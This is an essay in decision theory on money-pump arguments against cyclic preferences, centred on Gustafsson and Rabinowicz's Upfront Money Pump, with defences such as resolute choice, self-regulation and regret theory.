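Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, described another problem for agents with cyclic preferences. Let A+ be the full professorship with a bonus so small that Mr. S. still prefers C to it. He holds A, and the department head offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A+, stopping at the first refusal. At the last offer Mr. S. would keep C. Foreseeing this, he would keep B at the second offer, so he keeps A at the first. He has turned down swaps that would have given him the same job with a bonus, but he still has the job he started with and has lost no money. Rabinowicz still thought that a scheme for taking the agent's money would have to rely on the contentious kind of backward induction.

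Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump, published in 2020, showed that this was wrong. Mr. S. again holds A. This time the department head offers him A−, then B, then C, and stops as soon as Mr. S. accepts something. If Mr. S. refuses all three, he keeps A for free. Accepting A− would mean paying $1 to keep what he already has.

| Offer | He ends up with, if he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
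|---|---|---|---|
| C (last) | C | A | Accept |
| B | B | C | Accept |
| A− (first) | A− | B | Accept |

If the department head offered C, Mr. S. would take it, because he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and since he prefers B to C, he would take B. So refusing A− at the start would leave him with B. He prefers A− to B, so he pays $1 for a job he already has.

One might object that Mr. S. does nothing wrong by paying. He can't keep A by refusing A−, because he can't make himself turn down C later, and A− is the better of the two results open to him. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure is why Mr. S. can't rely on himself to keep A.

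Someone with complete and transitive preferences over the same options would not have to pay. If he reached the offer of C, he would end up with whichever of A and C he preferred. If he reached the offer of B, he would end up with his favourite of the three jobs, or one of his favourites if there were a tie. He would like that job at least as much as A, and he prefers A to A−, so by transitivity he would prefer it to A− and refuse to pay.

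### Why it helps that every choice ends the game

Backward induction tells Mr. S. to accept at each of the three offers, and accepting ends the game. Philosophers call a decision problem BI-terminating if every choice that backward induction prescribes in it is final in this way. This means that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume much less about how far Mr. S. trusts himself. They assume only that, as long as he has made no irrational choice, he chooses rationally and expects to choose rationally at any later point he can reach without making one. Their proof works by contradiction:

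1. Suppose that Mr. S. could rationally refuse A−. Then he would still be rational, and would still trust himself, when the department head offered B.
2. Suppose that he could rationally refuse B as well. Then he would still be rational when the department head offered C, and he would accept it, because he prefers C to A. When he considers B, he foresees this, so his choice is between B and C. He prefers B, so it would be irrational to refuse it. This contradicts the supposition that he could rationally refuse B.
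3. So if Mr. S. could rationally refuse A−, he would go on to accept B. He foresees this when he considers A−, so his choice is between A− and B. He prefers A−, so it would be irrational to refuse it. This contradicts the supposition that he could rationally refuse A−.

It is therefore irrational for Mr. S. to refuse A−. The proof never relies on his trusting himself after a mistake, because its reasoning about each later offer supposes that he was rational to refuse the earlier ones.

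The proof doesn't exclude the possibility that accepting A− is irrational too, so that Mr. S. goes wrong whatever he does. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that we can consistently suppose that accepting is rational. Mr. S. may well expect that he would take B if he refused, and in that case accepting is clearly the right choice.

The same proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. Suppose Mr. S. could rationally refuse the first swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can show that he would then end up with B. To get a contradiction, they would also have to show that accepting would have led to A−, which he prefers to B. But accepting may have been irrational, and they have assumed nothing about what he does after an irrational choice. If accepting would have led to C, he was right to refuse.

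### Pumps without backward induction

Other philosophers have tried to do without backward induction. Tom Dougherty's pump requires goods that come in units. Suppose a trader owns one unit each of A, B and C, and has cyclic preferences like Mr. S.'s. An exploiter offers her a unit of C for a unit of A, then a unit of B for a unit of C, and then a unit of A for a unit of B plus a small fee. She prefers to accept each offer whatever she does about the other two, so she doesn't need to predict anything. She accepts all three and ends up with the goods she started with, minus the fee.

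Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this pump covers fewer cases. It doesn't apply to jobs, for instance, and it requires that the trader's preference for an extra unit not depend on how many she already has. They add that her choice about one offer must not affect her later choices, which brings back the worry about irrational choices becoming a habit.

In John Cantwell's pump, let A−, B− and C− be the jobs A, B and C minus a fee too small to change how Mr. S. ranks them. He has to pick one of three pairs (A− or B, B− or C, C− or A) and then one option from that pair. He would take A− from the first pair, B− from the second and C− from the third. Whichever pair he picks, he pays for a job he could have had for free from another pair. But if he started with A and now has C−, he prefers his new job to his old one even after the fee, and the exploiter may have had to give up something to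 get the money. The Upfront Money Pump has neither problem, because Mr. S. keeps the job he had and the department head gains $1.

### Longer cycles and larger losses

The Upfront Money Pump also works for longer cycles. If Mr. S. had a cycle of ten jobs, the department head would first offer to let him keep his present job for a small fee. If he refused, he would be offered the second job in the cycle, then the third, and so on up to the tenth. Mr. S. would take the tenth job over his present one. Foreseeing this, he would accept the ninth job when it was offered, because he prefers it to the tenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so he would pay the fee at the start.

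Nor does the loss have to be small. Suppose that Mr. S. would always pay one more cent to move to the job he prefers, however much he had already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then arrange a very long series of offers, which ends like this:

- A for $0.03
- B for $0.02
- C for $0.01
- nothing further, so that he keeps A for free

Each offer costs one cent more than the next and is for a job that Mr. S. prefers to the next job offered. By the same reasoning as before, he accepts the first offer. If that offer is A for $1,000,000.02, he reasons backward through more than 100 million offers and then pays over a million dollars to keep his job.

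Few people with cyclic preferences would satisfy the supposition about the extra cent, and a professor earning $5,000 would be especially unlikely to. But Gustafsson's argument doesn't need a large loss. He thinks paying anything at all for what one could have kept is the sign of irrationality, whether the amount is $1 or $1 million.

### What the argument assumes

The pump by itself shows only how Mr. S. would choose. To conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson relies on six premises:

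- **Unexploitability.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free by turning down every offer.
- **A price for every strict preference.** If someone strictly prefers one option to another, she would still prefer it after some loss, perhaps a very small one.
- **Decision-tree separability.** What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.
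- **Limited backward induction.** An agent who has made no irrational choice chooses in the light of what she would rationally do later.
- **Possibility.** Someone with the cycle could face the series of offers.
- **No rational luck.** If some combination of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.

Separability is the premise that defenders of cyclic preferences most often reject, usually on behalf of agents who stick to a plan.

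The premise about prices rules out an agent who prefers A to B but would never give up anything to get A. What she gives up can be anything she cares about, not only money. It is less clear how the argument applies to an agent who cares only about things that come in whole units, such as cents, and who would not give up a whole unit for the option she prefers. Gustafsson suggests having her accept a small chance of losing a unit instead. The exploiter then gains only if she loses the unit, but he still risks nothing.

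The possibility premise matters for someone like Maurice, whose preferences depend on what he turns down. Suppose he prefers the mountains even to staying at home having refused Rome. His four-option ranking then contains a strict cycle. But nobody can money-pump him, because someone choosing between home and the mountains cannot stay at home having refused Rome.

Gustafsson's answer relies on his principle that two outcomes are the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks Maurice can rationally care whether he is a coward, but not which trip he refused in itself. Staying at home having refused Rome is then the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward, and someone could offer Maurice a choice between that and the mountains. So the pump is possible, but only if Gustafsson is right about what Maurice can rationally care about.

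### Why exploiters can be rare

Gustafsson uses the money pump to show that cyclic preferences conflict with a requirement of rationality in a possible situation. By the premise about luck, they are then irrational everywhere, because whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. Mr. S. may never meet a department head who sells jobs, but on this argument he is just as irrational as someone with the same preferences who does. Richard Pettigrew has objected to arguments of this kind that an agent may think it very unlikely that anyone will ever exploit her, and Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences may have good effects as well as bad ones. Both objections would be serious against the claim that acyclic preferences are more useful, but Gustafsson doesn't make that claim.

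This argument depends heavily on the premise about luck. Someone who thinks preferences are rational if they serve the agent well in the situations she is likely to face will reject that premise and will think the number of exploiters matters a great deal.

### Does being exploitable make someone irrational?

Rabinowicz accepted in 2000 that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable, but he denied that this alone proves them irrational. He argued that we also have to ask whether their preferences are well grounded, and that good grounds might outweigh the risk of a loss. Twenty years later, he and Gustafsson deliberately left the question open in a joint paper.

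He supported this view by comparing cyclic preferences with bets. Suppose a man has good reason to think that someone may brainwash him into doubting a hypothesis, H. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this will happen and leave him giving H a probability of ½. If it does happen, he now thinks, the true chance of H will be ¾. A bookmaker sells him two bets that are fair by these probabilities:

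- For $1, he gets $5 if the brainwashing happens.
- For $15, he gets $20 if H is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing doesn't happen.

If the brainwashing doesn't happen, he loses $1 on the first bet and gets back the $15 he paid for the second. If it does happen, he wins $4 on the first bet but loses $5 on the second, because he sells it back to the bookmaker for the $10 he now thinks it is worth. Either way, he loses $1 overall. He can't avoid the loss by foreseeing it if the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet to make it attractive and is known to be ready to make the last trade whatever the man did earlier. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable for him to distrust his future opinions. Rabinowicz argued that if a sure loss doesn't show that this man is irrational, it needn't show that Mr. S. is irrational either.

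Rabinowicz recognised that the comparison isn't perfect. The man loses money because he expects his later self to have worse opinions than he has now, whereas Mr. S. expects his preferences to stay the same. Rabinowicz replied by comparing Mr. S. to a couple who share their money but decide separately how to spend it. They can lose money to an exploiter even if each of them is rational, and he thought that a person's decisions at different times could be separate in much the same way.

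Brian Hedden offers a similar defence, comparing a person's successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two rational players end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that the players miss the better result because they want different things, whereas Mr. S.'s successive selves all have the same preferences and know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. The same reply seems to apply to the couple, if they lose money because they disagree. Mr. S. has nobody to disagree with, and only his cyclic preferences keep him from holding on to his job for free. That makes his loss harder to excuse, but it doesn't answer Rabinowicz's other point, that he might have good enough reasons for those preferences to be worth the dollar.

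## Can such an agent avoid the loss without changing its preferences?

Philosophers have suggested several ways for Mr. S. to keep both his cyclic preferences and his dollar. If one of them works, he does not need a reason for keeping those preferences that justifies losing the dollar. Each requires rejecting a premise of the argument based on the Upfront Money Pump, in which Mr. S. pays $1 at the first offer because he foresees that refusing would leave him with B.

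### Preferences too weak to charge for

The money-pump argument assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would give up something to get it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a forum post, describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but never by enough to part with even the smallest payment. The usual response is to charge such an agent only with some probability, as Gustafsson suggests for people who care only about whole units. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a cent costs a millionth of a cent on average. According to the post, a low enough probability may not exist either, because anyone running a lottery needs a physical method of producing events with the right probability. Nobody could toss enough coins to produce a chance of one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits. One commenter thought a one-in-a-billion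 lottery ticket would be cheap enough for practical purposes, but was told that only the agent can decide that.

The rejoinder has little force against Gustafsson, who holds that the prospects in his premise need only be possible, so a lottery that nobody could build would do. To be safe from every such lottery, the agent would have to refuse to accept even the smallest chance of a loss in order to get A instead of B. That seems a consistent attitude, and nobody can make money from an agent that has it. But the agent's cyclic preferences then affect its choices only when everything else is exactly equal. It would keep swapping for ever if the swaps were free, and stop as soon as they cost anything. The post's author concedes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C, and concludes that you can violate the axioms only when it doesn't matter.

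### Sticking to a plan

A more popular defence is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. Mr. S. could plan to refuse all three offers and then do so, which would let him keep A and pay nothing.

This defence requires giving up decision-tree separability. When the department head makes the last offer, Mr. S. can get only A or C, and he prefers C. If separability is right, his earlier plan to refuse can't by itself make refusing rational.

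Separability is compatible with memory, though people new to the premise sometimes complain that it describes agents without any. Mr. S. remembers everything, and he knew the whole series of offers from the start. Separability only stops him from treating what he remembers as a reason when it makes no difference to what he can still get. If he remembers promising a colleague that he would turn down C, taking C would break a promise. That changes the outcome, so he can treat the promise as a reason.

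Mark Machina proposed a case in which someone seems right to let the past count. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although the toss is over. Gustafsson attributes this preference to the mother's concern for fairness. Giving Benjamin the treat after Abigail has won the toss would be unfair, so it is a different outcome from giving it to him because he won. The mother's preference is therefore consistent with separability, and the case helps Mr. S. only if abandoning his plan would make things worse in some comparable way.

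*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an online reply to Gustafsson's book, rejects separability in defence of updateless agents. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even if it could now do better by departing from that policy. Suppose that a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he pays $100 to anyone he predicts would have paid him $10 on tails. Before the toss, someone disposed to pay expects to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs her $10. Separability requires her to refuse, but an updateless agent pays.

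The case for paying is that, before the toss, she prefers the policy of paying to the policy of refusing. Mr. S. has no favourite policy of this kind. Every plan that avoids the fee has a rival he prefers, and every one requires him, at some point, to turn down something he prefers to what he will get instead:

| Plan | Result | Where he acts against a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | A | At the last offer, since he prefers C to A |
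| Refuse A− and B, accept C | C | At the middle offer, since he prefers B to C |
| Refuse A−, accept B | B | At the first offer, since he prefers A− to B |

Being updateless would help Mr. S. carry out any of these plans, but it wouldn't help him choose one. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can reasonably choose something when all the options in the cycle are available, and vicious if no such choice would be justified. Resoluteness can help someone with a benign cycle avoid the loss, but someone with a vicious cycle has no plan that he could justify adopting.

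### How a plan could make him refuse C

Suppose Mr. S. has somehow settled on A as the option to keep. Gustafsson asks how this plan would lead him to refuse C when it is offered, and finds none of the possible answers convincing.

Mr. S. might simply act against his preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the job descriptions are meant to include everything Mr. S. cares about, and he prefers C after taking all of it into account. A defender might say that he is still better off than if he had never made the plan. That may have been a good reason for making it, but when the last offer comes, his only alternative to keeping A is C.

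Or the plan might change what he wants, so that he comes to prefer A to C. He then keeps his job, but his preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, because if someone can escape the pump only by adopting other preferences, there was presumably something wrong with the old ones. Gustafsson says the same about the finding that real people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly, since those who revise their preferences to avoid paying seem to have learned that something was wrong with them.

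The plan might instead bind Mr. S. so that he can no longer accept C. But people can normally break their plans. If Mr. S. could bind himself, he would have a further option at the start, which the Upfront Money Pump doesn't include. Gustafsson adds that we could include this option and make it so costly that Mr. S. would rather not use it.

A more modest policy is to follow a plan only as long as one doesn't prefer to abandon it. This could help someone with preferential gaps, who may have no preference either way when the time comes. It doesn't help Mr. S., because he does prefer to abandon his plan.

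The most promising answer is that Mr. S. cares about more than which job he has and what he pays for it. He might also care about sticking to his plans, or about not paying for what he could have had for free. The two possible results of the last offer would then be "A, as planned" and "C, after breaking my plan", and he may prefer the first. Gustafsson replies that by the time of the last offer, any reason Mr. S. had for making the plan is gone. Even on the day he made it, Mr. S. would rather have had C than A. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan merely because one made it.

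Gustafsson gives a similar reply about the dollar. Suppose Mr. S. hates paying for what he could have kept for free. Once he has refused A−, he can no longer end up doing that, so his hatred gives him no reason to refuse B or C. He can foresee this at the first offer, so he knows he won't keep A whatever he does. Gustafsson thinks the chance to keep A for free is then effectively lost, and that counting it against paying the dollar would be giving weight to a sunk cost.

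This is the weakest part of Gustafsson's case against resoluteness. Many people would rather take the job they like less than hand over a dollar for nothing, and they don't seem confused. Gustafsson admits that he relies on a substantive restriction on what people may rationally care about, which goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Maurice's holiday required the same kind of judgement, but here it is harder to make with confidence. *On Money-Pump Arguments* adds that the exploiter and the agent must agree about what the agent values. Someone who pays to travel from city to city in a circle may want the journeys themselves, in which case he gets what he paid for.

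Still, a dislike of exploitation wouldn't protect Mr. S. from everyone. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty warns readers not to let the exploiter distract them. The trader in his story sells ice cream, and he could be a kindly old man who wants everyone to have the flavour they prefer and asks only for a token payment. His customer would still lose money. To avoid this, she would have to care about the series of trades as a whole, regardless of who offered them or why.

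Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality in action applies to each choice separately rather than to a whole series, so it doesn't require anyone to be resolute. The defence, though, requires only that rationality allow resoluteness, and Gustafsson denies that it does.

### Whether he can keep A at all

Jordan Howard Sobel, Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak have raised nearly the opposite point, the worry that Mr. S. can't rely on himself to turn down C. If A is therefore unavailable to him at the first offer, he isn't paying for something he could have kept, and the premise of unexploitability doesn't apply to him. A defender of cycles has to choose between this objection and resolute choice, since a resolute Mr. S. can keep A.

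Gustafsson answers by defining a plan as available if the agent could follow it intentionally. This means that at each point he could do what the plan prescribes while intending to complete it. Mr. S. could refuse each offer while intending to refuse the rest, and nothing prevents him except his own preference for C.

Suppose the department head will hypnotise anyone who refuses twice into accepting C. Mr. S. could then not keep A for free whatever his preferences were, so paying $1 to leave early would be no evidence against them. In the actual pump, only his cyclic preferences prevent him from keeping A for free, which is why Gustafsson blames the preferences and not the payment.

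### Avoiding what one would reject from the full menu

Ahmed (2016) defended a policy of self-regulation in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*. This policy doesn't require Mr. S. to stick to a plan. As Gustafsson describes it, a self-regulating agent imagines a direct choice among the results of all the plans available to it and avoids, if it can, any move that might lead to a result it would reject in that choice. If Mr. S. were offered A, A−, B and C together, he would reject A−, because A is the same job without the fee. He therefore refuses A− at the first offer, accepts B when the department head offers it, and pays nothing.

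This conflicts with the premise about backward induction. Mr. S. foresees that refusing will leave him with B, and he prefers A− to B, but he refuses anyway because of a job he knows he won't keep. His refusal doesn't conflict with separability, because all four results still lie ahead of him when he makes his first choice.

Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction for the Upfront Money Pump also applies to self-regulating agents, so it is irrational for Mr. S. to refuse. Ahmed's first answer was that self-regulating agents keep their money even if they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he wants to know whether their preferences are rational. Ahmed's second answer was that an agent should take its later choices as given and then pick a result that it would have accepted from the full menu. Gustafsson objects that this is more or less self-regulation again,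 so Ahmed is assuming what he needs to show. That seems fair, but Gustafsson's proof also assumes something Ahmed needn't grant. Gustafsson infers from "Mr. S. foresees that he would take B" that "his choice is between A− and B", and someone who believes in self-regulation has no reason to accept that inference.

Ahmed's first answer bears directly on whether agents with cyclic preferences will lose money. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) reached a related result within a formal framework, showing that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

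Gustafsson therefore built a pump for self-regulating agents. Suppose that $2, like $1, is too little to change how Mr. S. ranks one job against another. He holds a plain ticket that will give him one of the three jobs, depending on the roll of a die. The table also shows two other tickets. The sour ticket has the same job in each row as the plain ticket, but adds a $1 fee to each. The shifted ticket moves each job down a row and adds a $2 fee.

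| The die shows | Plain ticket | Sour ticket | Shifted ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A − $1 | C − $2 |
| 3 or 4 | B | B − $1 | A − $2 |
| 5 or 6 | C | C − $1 | B − $2 |

Before rolling the die, the department head offers Mr. S. the sour ticket in exchange for the plain one. If Mr. S. refuses, the department head rolls the die and then offers to swap the job on the plain ticket for the one in the same row of the shifted ticket.

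Mr. S. would accept that swap whatever the die showed. If he drew A, he would pay $2 for C; if B, $2 for A; and if C, $2 for B. So refusing the sour ticket amounts to taking the shifted one. Both give him a one-in-three chance of each job, but the shifted ticket costs him $2 and the sour one $1. He therefore takes the sour ticket and pays $1 for chances he already had.

Self-regulation can't help him here, because it rules out a bad result only when there is a way to avoid it. He prefers the plain ticket to both the sour and the shifted ticket, so he would reject both if he could choose directly among all the plans, but they are the only two results he can expect.

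### An argument without any trades

In a footnote, Gustafsson uses the same tickets to make an argument that involves no offers, foresight or plans. We only have to ask whether Mr. S. prefers the plain ticket or the shifted one.

One answer comes from comparing equally likely results. The plain ticket and the shifted ticket each give Mr. S. one chance in three of A, of B and of C, but every prize from the shifted ticket comes with a $2 fee. If two gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, but one attaches a fee to every prize, it seems irrational not to prefer the one without fees. So Mr. S. should prefer the plain ticket.

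Comparing the tickets row by row gives the other answer. If the die shows 1 or 2, he gets C − $2 from the shifted ticket and A from the plain one, and he prefers C − $2. If it shows 3 or 4, he prefers A − $2 to B. If it shows 5 or 6, he prefers B − $2 to C. If one gamble gives him a result he prefers however the die lands, it seems irrational not to prefer that gamble. So he should prefer the shifted ticket.

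He can't strictly prefer each ticket to the other. Anyone with a strict cycle that survives small fees must therefore give up one of these two principles. People with transitive preferences can accept both. For example, someone who ranks the jobs A ≻ B ≻ C prefers the plain ticket when the die shows 1 or 2, so comparing the tickets row by row doesn't settle which one he should prefer.

To a defender of cycles, the row-by-row principle looks like the weaker of the two. To apply it, we have to use all three links of the cycle, one in each row, and then combine the verdicts as if they belonged to a single ranking. Someone who accepts cycles has already denied that pairwise comparisons must form a single ranking. The other principle compares each job only with the same job minus $2, so it doesn't depend on the cycle. If Mr. S. rejected it and took the shifted ticket, he would certainly be $2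 poorer and would have the same chance of each job.

But if Mr. S. gives up the row-by-row principle, he will prefer the plain ticket while knowing that, whatever the die shows, he will then wish he had the other one and would pay $2 to switch. That is how the department head made money from him in the pump. Someone who hates regret might therefore keep the row-by-row principle and accept the certain loss of $2. Most people find both principles hard to deny, so this is a strong argument against cycles. It still relies on the premise about prices, but not on separability or backward induction.

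### Endless offers

If money pumps also worked against people whose preferences are obviously fine, Mr. S's losing money to one would not show that his preferences are irrational. Some philosophers think infinite series of offers show that money pumps do work against such people. Suppose a colleague of his has job A and prefers more money to less. The department head makes her an endless series of $1 offers. She can stop whenever she likes and keep what she has received, but if she accepts every offer, she has to give it all back and pay an additional $1.

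At each point she does better by taking one more dollar and then stopping than by stopping now. So it may seem that she should accept every offer. If she did, she would pay $1 for a job she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson argues that foresight lets her avoid the loss. Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would foresee accepting all the others and ending up $1 poorer. She would do better to refuse, so rationality can't require her to accept. He also uses a slightly more cautious form of backward induction to show that rationality can't even permit her to accept them all.

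It is harder to say what she should do. She could plan to stop at $1,000, but when she got there she would have no reason not to go on to $2,000. She could instead decide by a random draw, with a 1% probability of refusing each offer. She would then almost certainly stop at some point, with $99 on average. But when the draw came out as a refusal, she might be tempted to draw again, which is much like the trouble Mr. S. has with his plan. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should disregard any reason that she would no longer find convincing later. That leaves her with the plan to refuse at once and keep A.

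She then passes up money she could certainly have had, and she would do so wherever she stopped. Gustafsson therefore can't treat passing up a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, or he would have to call her irrational too. He can only treat paying for something one could have kept for free as such a sign. This is one reason it matters that Mr. S. pays to keep the job he already has, rather than merely turning down a bonus.

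Some may find this distinction too fine to matter so much, since losing a dollar and forgoing one both leave a person a dollar short of what she could have had. But the cases also differ in the number of options. Mr. S. is in difficulty with only three jobs, while the colleague is in difficulty because there are infinitely many results and none is the best.

### What a loss proves

In 2013 Gustafsson himself argued that the exploiter was dispensable. Levy sets out the argument and replies to it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Suppose that Mr. S. has to make a single choice from A, B and C. There are no trades, so foresight and resoluteness can't help him, but Davidson and colleagues' original complaint still applies, since he will prefer another job to whichever he takes. On this view, vulnerability to a pump is only a symptom of a defect that is there anyway. Levy compares this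 to David Lewis's view of people who would accept a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Lewis thought their willingness to bet showed that they had contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and this concerned him rather than the risk that a bookmaker would exploit them.

Levy objects that preferences between pairs don't determine what someone prefers when all three options are available. Maurice could choose Rome from his three holidays without feeling like a coward. Levy thinks the same may hold even for someone whose preferences have no such explanation. Rationality may require her to treat "C instead of A" and "C instead of B" as equivalent, but she might still regard "C instead of both" differently, and so be content to choose A. She could also draw lots.

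This works for Maurice but is less convincing for Mr. S. If he is not allowed to care whether the job he turned down was A or B, it is hard to see why he is allowed to care that it was both. And if his preference for C over A is a judgement that C is the better job, adding B to the list gives him no reason to change his mind. Levy's reply is stronger if a preference is only a disposition to choose from a pair, which leaves open what Mr. S would do with three options.

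The argument from the single choice also begs the question if it assumes that it is irrational to take something when you could have had something you prefer. In a strict cycle, every option is of that kind, so a defender of cycles would never grant the premise. The pump relies instead on a premise he can accept, that nobody should knowingly pay for what he could have kept. A− is the same job as A with $1 less, so he can agree that taking it is a mistake without conceding anything about A, B and C.

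Dougherty also treats the loss as evidence about the preferences that lead to it. He imagines someone called Smith, whose preferences are cyclic when she compares single pints of ice cream but transitive once she owns two or more. His pump doesn't work on her because her preferences depend on how much ice cream she has. He still finds them irrational, and regrets that he can't extend his argument to her. If he is right about Smith, people can have irrational preferences of this kind without being open to his pump, so the loss can't be all that makes such preferences irrational.

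*a confusion about preference orderings*, another forum post, notes that some proponents care little about actual exploitation and treat hypothetical exploitation as a sign of inconsistency. But how good a sign it is depends on the assumptions behind the hypothetical case, including that the agent's past trades don't affect its current preferences. Rabinowicz, who wants to know whether the preferences are well grounded, doubts that hypothetical exploitation is a reliable sign at all.

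## Are there good reasons to have cyclic preferences?

If Rabinowicz is right that good grounds could make up for Mr. S.'s loss, we need to know what those grounds might be. Bar-Hillel and Margalit's *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?* catalogues candidate situations, in which a reflective person who sees the situation clearly may still choose in a circle. In the best-known cases, how much a difference counts depends on which two options we compare. If every difference always had the same weight, the differences would cancel out around the loop, as they did for the bettor, and no cycle could form.

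### Winning on most criteria

One simple way to get a cycle is to count criteria. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the voting paradox to a single person, with criteria in place of voters. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes his experiment, in which 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners:

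| | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

The students saw two partners at a time and had to pick one. Seventeen of them chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May attributed these cycles to students picking whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

The direction of May's 17 cycles is stronger evidence for his rule than their number. Three choices between pairs can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so 62 students tossing coins would produce about 15 cycles. But about half of those would run in each direction, while all 17 of May's ran in the direction his rule predicts. This also counts against critics who blamed the cycles on the lack of an option to express indifference, since indifferent students should have produced cycles in both directions.

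A common rule need not be a good one, however, and this one ignores how much better each partner is. Edward reports an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma that seems to avoid this fault. She is choosing between three apartments:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

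She prefers B to A because the extra space and lovely view outweigh the longer commute. She prefers C to B because still more space and a shorter commute outweigh the loss of the view. She prefers A to C because the view and an even shorter commute outweigh the loss of space. Each judgement sounds sensible, and she doesn't reach any of them merely by counting criteria.

But they can't all be right if space, views and time have fixed values. Suppose she would pay $5 a month for each square metre and $5 for each minute off her commute, and values the garden at $100 a month, the skyline at $200 and the wall at nothing. Then A is worth 200 + 100 − 25 = $275, B is worth 350 + 200 − 300 = $250, and C is worth 500 + 0 − 150 = $350. She should prefer C to A and A to B. Other prices could change the ranking but never produce a cycle, because each apartment would still have a single total. This holds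 even if a view is worth more in a large apartment than in a small one.

To keep her cycle, Thoma has to say that a square metre or a minute counts for more in one comparison than in another. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) bases its case for such preferences on nonlinear "differential utility functions". If 60 extra square metres can matter less than twice as much as 30, the differences no longer have to cancel out. That makes the cycle possible, but she would still need a reason to value space by how much two apartments differ in size rather than by what she could do with it in the one apartment she will live in.

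### Comparing gambles state by state

The same pattern can arise with money alone. Suppose that three states of the world are equally likely, and that three gambles pay these amounts in dollars:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each gamble gives a one-in-three chance each of $1, $2 and $3. Any expected-utility agent is therefore indifferent between them, whatever its utility function.

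Suppose someone prefers whichever of two gambles is more likely to pay more. Gamble b pays more than a in states 2 and 3, c pays more than b in states 1 and 3, and a pays more than c in states 1 and 2. So he prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. The states are analogous to voters, and *Voting paradox with a single voter* uses this analogy to argue that intransitive choices can be justified.

David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory, which can produce the opposite cycle. A regretful agent feels elation or regret in each state when she compares her payoff with what the other gamble would have given her. She prefers the gamble that gives her more elation than regret on average over the states. The theory usually assumes that large differences matter disproportionately, so that getting $1 instead of $3 causes more regret than getting $1 instead of $2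 and getting $2 instead of $3 put together.

Comparing gambles a and b shows how the two cycles are related. Gamble a pays $2 more than b in state 1 and $1 less in every other state.

| How the differences count | Sum for a against b | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Only which gamble pays more | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | b ≻ a |
| In proportion to their size | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | a ∼ b |
| By the square of their size | 4 − 1 − 1 = +2 | a ≻ b |

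The comparisons of b with c and of c with a involve the same three differences in another order, so counting wins gives the cycle b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ b, and squaring the differences gives the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. The middle row is the only one without a cycle.

The example illustrates a more general result. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, concluded that regret-based preferences must be intransitive unless they conform to expected utility theory. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found counterexamples to one of that paper's propositions, that transitive and continuous regret preferences always treat gambles with the same chances of the same prizes as equally good. The main theorem could still be true, but a proof that relied on this proposition would need repair. The result also depends on comparing gambles state by state. In *Transitive regret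 over statistically independent lotteries* (2014), Bikhchandani and Segal let the agent compare each prize with everything the other gamble might have paid, and found that regret could then be transitive without reducing to expected utility.

The likelier-winner rule leads to bad choices when the gambles win by unequal margins. If one gamble pays $2, $2 and nothing in the three states, and another pays $1, $1 and $1 million, the rule selects the first. That choice suits a player who is paid for beating a rival die, but not someone who wants the money.

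Both cyclic agents will also pay for nothing in a single choice, without a money pump. If we take 10 cents off every prize in b, it still pays more than a in two states, so the man who counts wins prefers it, although a offers the same chances of the same prizes without the charge. The woman who squares the differences will give up 10 cents to have a instead of b, because 1.9² − 1.1² − 1.1² = 1.19, which is more than zero. Both choices violate the principle Gustafsson's tickets relied on, that if two gambles are equally good, nobody should prefer one to the other after a fee is taken off each of its prizes.

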